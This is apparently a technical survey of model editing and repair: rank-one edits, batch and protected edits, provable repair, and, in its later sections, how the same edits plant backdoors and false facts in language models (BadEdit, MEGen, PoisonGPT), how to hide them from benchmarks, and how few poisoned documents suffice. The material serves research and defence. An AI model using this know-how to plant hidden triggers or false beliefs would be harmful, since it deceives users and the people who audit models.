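A language model keeps a vector for each token of a text and updates it in every layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the feed-forward network expands the vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix W that reduces it to 4,096 numbers (Trodet, 2025, *LLM Poisoning*). The layer adds these to the token's vector.

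*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) calls W's input vector a key, k, and its output vector a value, v = Wk. When the model reads "the Space Needle", the key represents the tower and the value encodes what the model has learned about it, such as its location in Seattle. If the columns of K are all the stored keys and the columns of V are their values, W is roughly the matrix that minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖².

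To find out where a model recalls facts, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements. Adding random noise to each subject's tokens reduced the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then kept the noise but restored the original vector at a single token and layer. Restoring it at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. When they restored only one component's output at that token, the feed-forward networks brought back up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

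### The rank-one update

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), has three steps:

1. Generate 50 short random texts, add the subject to the end of each, and average the keys at the subject's last token. This gives k*.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer when v* replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to the old ones.
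3. Change W so that it maps k* to v*.

Only the third step changes the weights. Let Δ be the change to W, and let r = v* − Wk* be the difference between the new value and the old one. W minimises the squared error on the stored pairs, so adding Δ raises that error by exactly ‖ΔK‖². The best edit makes this increase as small as possible while satisfying Δk* = r.

Let C = KKᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. They call it the uncentred covariance of the keys. Each row δ of Δ then contributes δᵀCδ to the error, the same expression that gave the change in clean scores for a linear classifier, with keys in place of pictures. For row i, the condition is δ·k* = rᵢ. At the constrained minimum, the gradient 2Cδ must be a multiple of k*, so δ must be a multiple of C⁻¹k*. The condition determines which multiple, and stacking the rows gives

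Δ = r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

A column multiplied by a row is a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. The change in the value of any other key k is

Δk = r · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction measures how much k overlaps with the edited key, weighted by the inverse covariance, and equals 1 when k is the edited key. Every side effect in this layer is therefore a scaled copy of r, the change meant for the edited fact. If a neighbouring subject has an overlap of 0.6, its value receives 60% of the change.

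Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, C and W are both the identity matrix, and the edit must map (1, 0) to (1, 1). Then r is (0, 1), and the edited matrix adds the first number of every key to the second number of its value. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with (1, 0), so its value stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so its value changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.4).

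Now suppose that the model uses keys along (0.6, 0.8) much more heavily, so that the average squared length of keys is ten times as large in that direction as at right angles to it. The formula then produces a different edit:

| Key | Shift with identity covariance | Shift when (0.6, 0.8) is common |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.60) | (0, 0.09) |
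| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.64) |

With the covariance, the edit barely affects the common key but now shifts the rare key a good deal. This lowers the average damage but concentrates it on associations that seldom appear in the Wikipedia sample.

In Llama-3.1-8B, such an edit would normally change all 58.7 million weights of the matrix, although the two vectors that describe the edit contain only 18,432 numbers.

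### How well ROME kept neighbouring facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their data set of invented facts, changing one fact at a time. The neighbour column shows the share of questions about similar subjects for which the model still gave the old, correct answer a higher probability than the new one.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | Also for paraphrases | Neighbours preserved |
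|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's movement | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Limiting how far fine-tuning could move each weight protected most neighbouring facts, but the model often returned to the old answer when the question was reworded. ROME handled paraphrases better than fine-tuning, and the model's score on neighbouring facts fell by only 2.7 points.

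One test edit changed Pierre Curie's field of work to medicine. Two other methods, which use an auxiliary network to compute the weight changes, each caused the model to give medicine as the physicist Robert Millikan's field too. After the edit with ROME, the model still described Millikan as an astronomer, the same mistake it had made before. Fifteen volunteers compared texts generated after editing with ROME and after the limited fine-tuning. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

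ROME edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is Seattle's landmark" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" start from different subjects, so they have different keys and need separate edits. This is a fault when correcting a fact, because the model can end up contradicting itself, but it is an advantage by the stricter standard of surgery, which counts every unplanned change against an edit.

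### Many facts at once

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the approach to large batches of facts with a method called MEMIT. Let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts, V₁ their new values and K₀ the keys to preserve, and let R = V₁ − WK₁. MEMIT minimises

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between ROME and MEMIT is that ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT treats it as one more error to reduce. For a single fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = k*ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k*. In the two-dimensional example with identity covariance, q is 1, so the edited key gets only half of its new value and the shift of (0.6, 0.8) also halves. MEMIT therefore does less damage but leaves the edit incomplete, and the same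 trade-off applies to every fact in a batch.

The method could handle about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods. When the edits mixed different kinds of fact, such as employers and birthplaces, its performance matched the average of its performance on each kind separately. Some kinds of fact remained hard to change without affecting similar subjects.

### Protecting a set of keys exactly

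A method called AlphaEdit goes further and permits only changes that have no effect on the preserved keys. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, compute a matrix P that removes from Δ every direction that those keys use, so that ΔPK₀ = 0. The edited matrix then gives each preserved key exactly its old value:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The loss no longer needs a term for K₀, but Fang and colleagues still penalize the size of the edit and changes to facts they have already edited.

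In the two-dimensional example, protecting the key (0.6, 0.8) leaves only the direction (0.8, −0.6) for edits. The edit can still map (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the output for (0.6, 0.8) no longer shifts. However, the output for (0, 1) shifts more than before, by (0, −0.75), because that key is unprotected.

The guarantee is also approximate in practice. Fang and colleagues collect K₀ from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. A key in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 numbers, so 100,000 keys would normally leave no direction completely free. They therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01. This eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the keys along that direction. With this cut-off, the total squared change in the preserved values is at most a hundredth of the edit's squared L2 norm.

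An edit is also harder to make if the new fact's key lies mostly in protected directions. If only a tenth of the key's length lies in free directions, the edit must be ten times as large as it would be without protection. The size penalty discourages such large edits, so the model may not fully learn the new fact.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 changes from CounterFact in each of three models, in batches of 100:

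| Model | Neighbours before | New answer preferred, MEMIT | Neighbours, MEMIT | New answer preferred, AlphaEdit | Neighbours, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 89.5% | 65.7% | 51.6% | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | 83.1% | 98.6% | 63.6% | 99.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.5% | 94.7% | 60.5% | 99.5% | 66.4% |

AlphaEdit did better than MEMIT on both measures in all three models, but the neighbour score still fell by 8 to 22 points. The method is supposed to leave preserved knowledge unchanged, but its guarantee covers only the sampled keys and their weighted sums. A neighbour outside the sample can have a key that lies partly in the free directions, where it is likely to overlap with the edited key because the two subjects are similar. A sentence also produces a key at every token, and a change at any of them can alter the answer.

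### Thousands of successive edits

Small shifts add up when an owner keeps editing the same model. If each edit moves an unrelated value by 1% of the length of r in a random direction, 1,000 edits move it by about 32% of that length, because the total shift grows with the square root of the number of edits. If all the shifts point the same way, the total is ten times the length of r.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found this kind of decline when it applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. The neighbour score fell continuously as edits accumulated. MEMIT also overwrote some of its earlier edits, though only about a third as many as ROME did.

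AlphaEdit delays the decline. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000.

| Model | New answer preferred: 2,000 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | Neighbours: before | 2,000 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% | 87.1% | 66.5% | 46.7% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% | 89.5% | 69.0% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
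| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% | 83.4% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 62.2% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models chose between the old and new answers at about chance level, on both edited facts and neighbours. GPT-J's recovery at 10,000 edits is odd, because later edits should add to the damage from earlier ones. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation, so the 5,000-edit results also need some caution.

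General abilities also declined, most clearly in Llama-3 8B, which started with the best scores. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, was stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, although none of the edits were related to refusals. GPT-J, which started with lower scores, changed much less.

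Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models wrote incoherent text, although their preferred answers matched the published results. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the published code for generating text, but fixing it improved only the unedited models' output. They couldn't determine whether the edits or another fault in the code caused the remaining problem.

The method also worked unevenly on newer models. On Qwen2.5-3B, it succeeded on 99.8% of the edits, and the neighbour score fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Gemma-2 2B, it succeeded on 45% of the edits. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the token's vector, so a value computed for the ordinary design has a different effect. The method also failed on Phi-3, but that model scored close to chance before any edit, which suggests that the test didn't work on it.

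### Tests closer to ordinary use

Most of these scores compare the probabilities of two given answers, whereas users see whatever the model writes. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edited models on questions from three standard question-answering collections that the models had originally got wrong. They found four habits in earlier evaluations that made edits look better than they were:

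- The test question was identical to the one in the edit, with no instructions around it.
- The evaluation supplied the correct beginning of the answer before asking for each next token.
- It cut off the model's reply at the length of the correct answer.
- It gave partial credit for wrong answers that shared tokens with the right one.

The table compares this kind of evaluation with a realistic one for Llama-3 8B. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE store the edits in memory outside the original weights.

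| Method | Success after one edit, older evaluation | Success after one edit, realistic | Success after 1,000 edits, realistic | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

Much of the drop in success after a single edit came from text that the older evaluation had cut off. In a controlled comparison, ROME's success rate on plain questions was 95.4% when the reply was cut off at the length of the correct answer and 47.8% when the model ended the reply itself. Some edited models repeated the answer endlessly. After an edit about April Fools' Day, one model produced the planted answer "April 1st", followed by a claim that it ends at noon on April 2nd.

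ROME and MEMIT collapsed after 1,000 edits partly because the edits were applied one at a time. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 facts in a single batch, but its success rate was still below 30%. Yang and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit. They also left out questions that require reasoning from an edited fact, so their results don't show whether a model edited to give someone a new employer will also name the right city for that person's office.

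Single edits had much milder side effects in these tests. Yang and colleagues report that every method left unrelated answers mostly unchanged after one edit. An attacker who wants to add one behaviour needs only one edit or a small batch, so the collapse after thousands of edits offers little protection against backdoors.

### From facts to triggers

A fact belongs to one subject, and its key varies only moderately with the surrounding text, but a trigger has to work in contexts as different as a film review, a tax question and a computer program. The key at the trigger's last token includes some information from all the text before it. If the edit uses an average key and the key in a particular context has an overlap of 0.7 with that average, the value moves only 70% of the way to its target, which may not be enough to produce the planted response. Keys from clean inputs also need to have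 an overlap close to zero. Using a rare word as the trigger helps with both requirements, because its keys are likely to lie in directions that ordinary text seldom uses.

*BadEdit* (2024), which cites the 2021 surgery paper, treats a backdoor as this kind of association, with the trigger as the subject and the attacker's chosen response as the fact. This lets the attacker write the backdoor into a few feed-forward matrices with about 15 examples, far fewer than poisoning-based tuning of a language model usually needs. The overlap formula suggests checking other tasks too after the edit, because clean accuracy on the attacked task will miss most of the damage if the keys that overlap with the trigger's belong to another task.

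*MEGen* (2024) extends the idea from classification to free text. It generates a trigger that suits the task and the user's instructions, which makes the trigger less conspicuous than a string such as "cf". It then edits the model with a small batch of poisoned examples. A trigger that fits naturally into a request is also more likely to appear there by accident.

One changed value can make a particular next word likely, but the rest of the sentence depends on the text the model has already written. Zeng and colleagues note that such edits lose exact control over the wording as the planted response gets longer. Their backdoor avoids this problem by giving each token of the response its own dormant unit. Other researchers have shown that edits to feed-forward matrices can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests when a trigger is present.

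These attacks don't transfer reliably between models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that backdoors made by weight editing worked on earlier models but lost much of their effect on modern open ones. One possible reason, suggested by AlphaEdit's failure on Gemma-2, is that a formula derived for one design of feed-forward layer may not suit another.

In *PoisonGPT*, an early public demonstration from 2023, Huynh and Hardouin described how they had inserted a false fact, rather than a trigger, into GPT-J while leaving its behaviour on other subjects normal. According to the AI Incident Database, the edited model named the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the Moon. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the laboratory that made GPT-J.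 They stated on the page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but not that it would give false information.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the edit and were unlikely to. On a test with 10,000 questions, each wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points, and the test may not include a question about the Moon landing.

### How selective an edit can be

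In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated vectors are usually almost perpendicular, which makes it easier to change a model's response to one input without changing its response to others. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) uses this to develop a theory of how selective an edit can be. It concludes that selectivity depends more on the intrinsic dimension of the model's feature vectors (roughly, the number of directions in which they vary substantially) than on the number of entries in each vector.

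A standard result in geometry shows why dimension is so important. Suppose an edit takes effect only when an input's vector lies within 60° of a chosen direction. If the vectors of clean inputs point in random directions in a space of d dimensions, the share that falls within that angle is at most e^(−d/8):

| Dimensions | Largest possible share of clean inputs affected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29% |
| 50 | 0.2% |
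| 100 | 0.0004% |

ROME's update has no such threshold, so even a small overlap has some effect. With identity covariance and random keys of equal length, the average squared overlap in d dimensions is 1/d, as it was for the face vectors. A typical clean value would therefore shift by about 10% of the intended change in 100 dimensions, and by about 1% in 10,000.

*Stealth edits to large language models* reports that the vectors' intrinsic dimension is typically much lower than their number of entries, so a model with thousands of entries per vector has less room for selective edits than one might expect. Intrinsic dimension was highest about halfway through the models, where edits also worked best. Measuring the intrinsic dimension can therefore help an editor choose a layer, or help an owner estimate how easily somebody could hide an edit in the model.

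A result for randomly chosen inputs is weak evidence of how an edit affects inputs that resemble the edited one. Neighbouring facts, paraphrases and texts with part of a trigger all have vectors closer to the edited direction than those of random inputs. If the editor narrows the range in which the edit takes effect, it is less likely to affect neighbouring inputs, but it also stops working when the wording or context changes.

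GRACE, which the theory covers as a variant of the same mechanism, makes extremely narrow edits. After 1,000 GRACE edits, Llama-3 8B preserved every unrelated answer in tests by Yang and colleagues, but gave the new answer to only 2.2% of the edited questions under realistic conditions. Even in the more lenient evaluation, after a single edit, adding task instructions to the question reduced the score from 99.8% to 41.2%. A backdoor this narrow would fail in most contexts where its trigger appeared.

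## Patches and repairs: the same edits for benign ends

As the first section noted, a patch and a backdoor can be the same edit to the weights. For example, the same matrix, edited with Zehavi and colleagues' projection, could help a fugitive escape a face-recognition system or help a company honour a customer's request not to be recognised.

A benign edit would differ from a malicious one in its purpose, its disclosure and the consent of the people affected, but an edit can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A company that quietly corrects an embarrassing reply has a benign purpose but hasn't disclosed the edit. The owner of a dialogue system may agree to a planted product recommendation that users would reject if they knew about it. Disclosing the trigger also lets people test what the edit does.

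### Patching a dialogue system

Zhang and colleagues tested two benign edits on dialogue systems with 22 million parameters. They trained one system on film dialogue and the other on everyday conversations. They assumed that an editor would no longer have the original training data, so they set aside part of each data set for the edit.

The first edit was meant to stop offensive replies, identified by a list of bad words. About 1.3% of the sentences in the film data contained such a word, but 2.2% of the system's replies did. This edit has no trigger, so it has to change replies to ordinary messages.

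The second edit has the same form as a backdoor. When a message contained "May the force be with you" at any point between sentences, the system was supposed to answer "And also with you". Zhang and colleagues compared poisoning-based tuning with the dynamic surgery method:

| Edit | Measure | Before | Poisoning-based tuning | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offensive replies | Offensive replies | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
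| | Average BLEU | 0.148 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| | Consistency | – | 0.312 | 0.390 |
| Star Wars reply | F-score | – | 98.09% | 98.94% |
| | Average BLEU | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| | Consistency | – | 0.157 | 0.330 |

The F-score combines two kinds of error: missing the planted reply and giving it when the message doesn't contain the quotation. The test had 3,179 messages with the quotation and 3,179 without, so the scores correspond to about 120 errors after tuning and 70 after surgery. They don't show how many of these were unwanted replies, the fault that motivated surgery.

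Both methods added the new behaviour, and surgery preserved more of the old one, but most of the inconsistency remained. For the Star Wars edit, a linear relation with the old scores accounts for only 11% of the variation in the new ones after surgery, and 2% after tuning (the squared correlations). Surgery also changed 5 million parameters, almost a quarter of the network, so the edit wasn't sparse.

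Some of the inconsistency may have little to do with the patches. The film replies had at most ten words and the everyday replies at most twenty, so changing one word can alter a reply's BLEU score considerably. Each edit also trained the model further on new conversations, for 20,000 steps of 64 examples, which is about 128 passes through the film data or 204 through the everyday data. That much training would probably have changed many replies even without a patch. A control run on the same conversations, with no new behaviour to learn, would show how many.

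The edits barely changed human ratings. Three people rated the fluency and relevance of replies to 300 messages from each data set, without knowing which system had written them. Average scores for the original and edited systems never differed by more than 0.14 points, while the standard deviations were around 1.

Individual replies could be quite different, though. Asked "what do you mean?", the original film system used an obscenity to say that something was empty. The tuned system answered "people who will help our cause", and the surgically edited one answered "i mean it's a good story", which keeps the original reply's opening. Zhang and colleagues chose this example themselves, so it only illustrates the difference.

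Sending users these patches instead of the whole model would also save much less data than the 26 KB edit to the image classifier would. At four bytes per number, 5 million new values take 20 MB, and recording which of the 22 million weights changed takes nearly 3 MB more. The whole model would take 88 MB before compression.

### Repair as a linear programme

Training a network to fix an error does not guarantee that the patch will work, even on the inputs it was meant to correct. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents a method that guarantees the correction for inputs the owner specifies.

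Consider a network of units that output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units are active, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The inputs that activate the same units form a linear region. A simplified version of one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples has one input x and two units:

a = max(x, 0)

b = max(x − 1, 0)

y = b − a

When x is between 0 and 1, only a is active and y = −x. When x is above 1, both are active and y = −1. Suppose the owner wants to change y from −0.5 to a value between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and from −1 to a value between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5.

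The weight that multiplies x in b affects both the size of b's output and the point at which b becomes active. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 moves that point from x = 1 to x = 0.5. The output for a given input is therefore a non-linear function of the weights, and finding a repair even within one layer is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by keeping two copies of the weights. The first copy never changes and determines which units are active. The second calculates their values, and the repair changes only this one. The linear regions then stay where they were. If p is the change in a's weight on x and q the change in b's, the new outputs are

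- at x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5p
- at x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q

Both conditions are linear in p and q. The first requires p to be between 0.6 and 1. The second requires 1.5q − 1.5p to be between 0.8 and 1. The total change, |p| + |q|, is smallest at p = 0.6 and q = 1.133. Minimising such a total under linear inequalities is a linear programme, which standard software can solve efficiently for many thousands of weights.

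| x | Before | Repaired, with two copies | Same weights in an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.80 | −0.73 |
| Just below 1 | −1.00 | −1.60 | −0.47 |
| Just above 1 | −1.00 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| 1.5 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The repaired network meets both conditions, but its output now jumps at x = 1 and has changed for every positive input. The last column shows why the network needs two copies. In an ordinary network with the new weights, b becomes active at 0.47, and the output at 0.5 misses its target.

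For a finite set of inputs, the method either satisfies every condition with the smallest change to the chosen layer, measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest single change, or proves that no change to that layer's second copy can satisfy them all. A small change in the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in the outputs, as the linear examples in an earlier section showed. An owner who needs to keep the answers to particular inputs can add those inputs to the conditions, which preserves the answers exactly.

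The method can also cover infinitely many inputs in networks made of such units. A linear function stays within linear limits throughout a region if it does so at the region's corners. To keep y between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, it is enough to check y at x = 0.5, at x = 1.5, and as x approaches 1 from each side. Reducing a's weight by 0.2 keeps y within these limits. But the number of regions can grow very quickly with the dimension of the input set, and Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the regions only for lines and flat two-dimensional slices.

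### Drawdown

Sotoudeh and Thakur call the damage a repair does elsewhere "drawdown" and measure it as the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on inputs unlike the repaired ones. The table compares their method with fine-tuning all parameters. For the first two tasks, the range shows results from two fine-tuning settings.

| Network | Inputs to repair | Drawdown, provable repair | Drawdown, fine-tuning |
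|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in nine classes | 752 photographs that often fool classifiers | 5.3 | 13.4–15.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 100 lines from a clear image to a foggy one | 2.4 | 3.2–31.4 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 10 two-dimensional slices | 0 | 11.9 |

Provable repair's advantage is less clear than it appears in the table. The photograph result comes from the layer with the least drawdown, and repairs to earlier layers did much more damage. On digits, the better fine-tuning setting raised accuracy on other foggy images by 60.0 points, against 42.9 for provable repair, with only slightly more drawdown. However, fine-tuning gave no guarantee covering every image along each line, and a poor choice of settings made the results much worse.

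Drawdown normally measures the overall fall in accuracy, so it can miss individual answers that changed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 93.6% to 88.3%, but anywhere from 5.3% to 18.1% of answers could have changed between right and wrong. In the aircraft test, however, the original network had handled all 5,466 inputs correctly, so drawdown there is an exact count of negative flips, or answers that went from right to wrong. Provable repair caused none and fine-tuning caused 650.

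The aircraft repair didn't remove the fault everywhere. The network has five input variables, and the guarantee covers only the ten slices. On another 5,466 inputs where the original network broke the safety rule, the repaired one still broke it on 290 of them.

### Later guarantees and their limits

Later methods don't need a second copy of the weights. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) and *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) both keep the network's original design. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), Tao and Thakur calculate limits on the outputs over a whole region of inputs as a function of the new weights, then choose weights that keep those limits within the permitted range. They applied this to image classifiers and to BERT.

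*WARP* (2026) repairs a layer inside a text classifier. It approximates the effect of a weight change as linear, then solves for a change that meets explicit conditions on which answers to correct and which to preserve. Because the approximation isn't exact, it solves the problem repeatedly and bases its guarantees on the margins in the result.

In *Neural network editing*, Fu (2024) objects that changing weights can alter a network's behaviour everywhere. Fu's alternative guarantees that the fault is removed and changes the function only near it. The small example above supports the objection, since just two conditions changed the output for every positive x.

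Limiting the number of changed weights makes guaranteed repair harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether a network can be made to behave correctly on every input in a region by changing at most k parameters. Even checking whether one choice of weights works can be difficult. The paper gives upper bounds on the problem's complexity and conjectures that they are exact. Sotoudeh and Thakur's programme is easier partly because it minimises the size of the changes instead of their number.

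A mathematical guarantee can also fail when a computer rounds the weights. The smallest repair usually only just meets the conditions, as the outputs of −0.80 and −0.20 do in the example. Rounding q from 1.133 to 1.13 moves the second output to −0.205, which breaks the condition. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which certifies that edits to small networks remove one behaviour and preserve others, therefore distinguishes proofs with a margin larger than the rounding error from proofs with no margin.

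In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), language models edited small clinical networks and removed all 16 flaws they had detected. A search of about 20 million further requests for each repair found no newly broken decisions in 12 cases and one in each of two others. But rounding caused serious failures. Some edits used weights as large as 20 million, and every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed in 16-bit arithmetic, whose standard format can't represent numbers above 65,504. One such network was right on only 56.6% of requests.

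The same experiments included an alternative, fine-tuning with the networks' original training schedule, which took about three seconds and repaired all 18 test networks in every run. A scripted repair also fixed all 18. Although it was given the rule each network had broken, it changed correct decisions to wrong ones in six of them, as many as 5,074 in the worst case.

### Correcting errors in vision models

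A correction should usually extend to similar mistakes. If a classifier labels a photograph of volleyball as basketball, its owner will want it to label other volleyball photographs correctly too. But a broader correction is more likely to change answers that were right.

In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off by correcting one error at a time. They trained a second network to select which weights in three feed-forward layers may change. They trained it on photographs with a piece of another image pasted in, and it had to find a small set of weights that could be changed to restore the original prediction. To correct a real error, they then train only the selected weights, between 0.83% and 12.4% of the network.

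Their test for side effects is deliberately hard, using 2,071 images that the original classifier labels correctly but with less than 0.05 between the two highest probabilities. The locality rate is the share of these images that the classifier still labels correctly after an edit, and the negative flip rate is the share it now gets wrong. In their comparison of ways to select weights, the plotted locality rates lie roughly between 76% and 92%, so correcting a single photograph made the classifier mislabel about 170 to 500 of these borderline images. The negative flip rate would presumably be much lower on ordinary photographs.

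Editing fewer weights preserved more of the borderline answers but corrected fewer similar mistakes. The choice of weights mattered most in the sparsest edits. When edits changed less than 1.65% of the network, randomly chosen weights gave a clearly worse trade-off than the learned selection.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses rank-one updates to remove backdoors. The method edits a layer so that an image with the trigger produces the same internal values as a cleaned version of that image. The owner must therefore already know what the trigger looks like. The method estimates which layer contributes most to the error and can switch to another layer as the repair proceeds.

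| Method | Cleaned images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Rank-one, last layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Rank-one, selected layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Rank-one, selected layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

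With 20 cleaned images, the repair nearly eliminated both backdoors and reduced accuracy by at most 0.21 points. With one image, selecting the layer weakened the ImageNet backdoor further than editing the last layer did, but it also reduced accuracy by 1.1 points more. These are all global measures, which don't show how many individual answers changed. The CIFAR-10 repair with 20 images had a net loss of six correct answers in 10,000, but it could have changed anywhere from six to 1,272 answers.

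They also corrected a skin lesion classifier that treated coloured patches in photographs as evidence that a lesion was benign. It had learned this from training data in which some photographs of benign lesions included such patches. Before the repair, it correctly labelled 87.5% of benign lesions with patches and 61.5% of those without. After the repair, which used ten cleaned images, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%, and overall accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.0%.

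The repair changed the classifier's answers from right to wrong on at least a quarter of the patched images. The classifier had labelled many of them correctly only because of the patches, and the repair was meant to remove that shortcut, so a count of negative flips would wrongly suggest severe damage. An instance-wise measure like this is useful here only if the owner first separates the images whose answers depended on the fault from those the repair should leave alone.

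## Poisoned data, flipped bits and the detection of edits

An attacker can add a triggered response to a model without editing its weight file. They can put poisoned examples in the training data, as Gu and colleagues showed, or flip a few bits in the memory of the machine that runs the model. Each method requires different access and leaves different evidence.

### Three routes to a backdoor

| | Poisoned training data | Direct weight edit | Bits flipped in memory |
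|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to add examples to data that somebody else trains on | The ability to change the weight file | Code running on the same machine as the model, and knowledge of the weights |
| Data | Tens to thousands of triggered examples | None to a few thousand examples | A small sample of ordinary inputs |
| Computation | None beyond the developer's own training run | From minutes on a laptop to a full training run | A search for suitable bits beforehand |
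| Parameters changed | Nearly all, in full fine-tuning | From three weights to whole matrices | From one to some hundreds |
| Typical side effects | Small changes spread over many inputs | From none measured to a ruined model | Often a small loss of accuracy, which lasts until the model is reloaded |

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a share of the training data, such as the 10% that was enough for Gu and colleagues' digit classifiers. For large language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites this near-constant number as one reason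 for concern about models that learn from the public web.

Attacks during fine-tuning can need even fewer poisoned examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that 20 triggered examples among 440 made five small language models comply with 56% to 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The trigger made little difference to the smallest model, which complied with 84% of harmful requests with it and 78% without it. In another experiment, poisoning 1% of 52,000 training examples taught three models to insert a particular line of code into 64% to 72% of their replies about the programming language Python. An attack without a trigger, meant to make the same models mention a brand name in every reply, poisoned 10% of the examples but worked in only 4% to 7.4% of replies.

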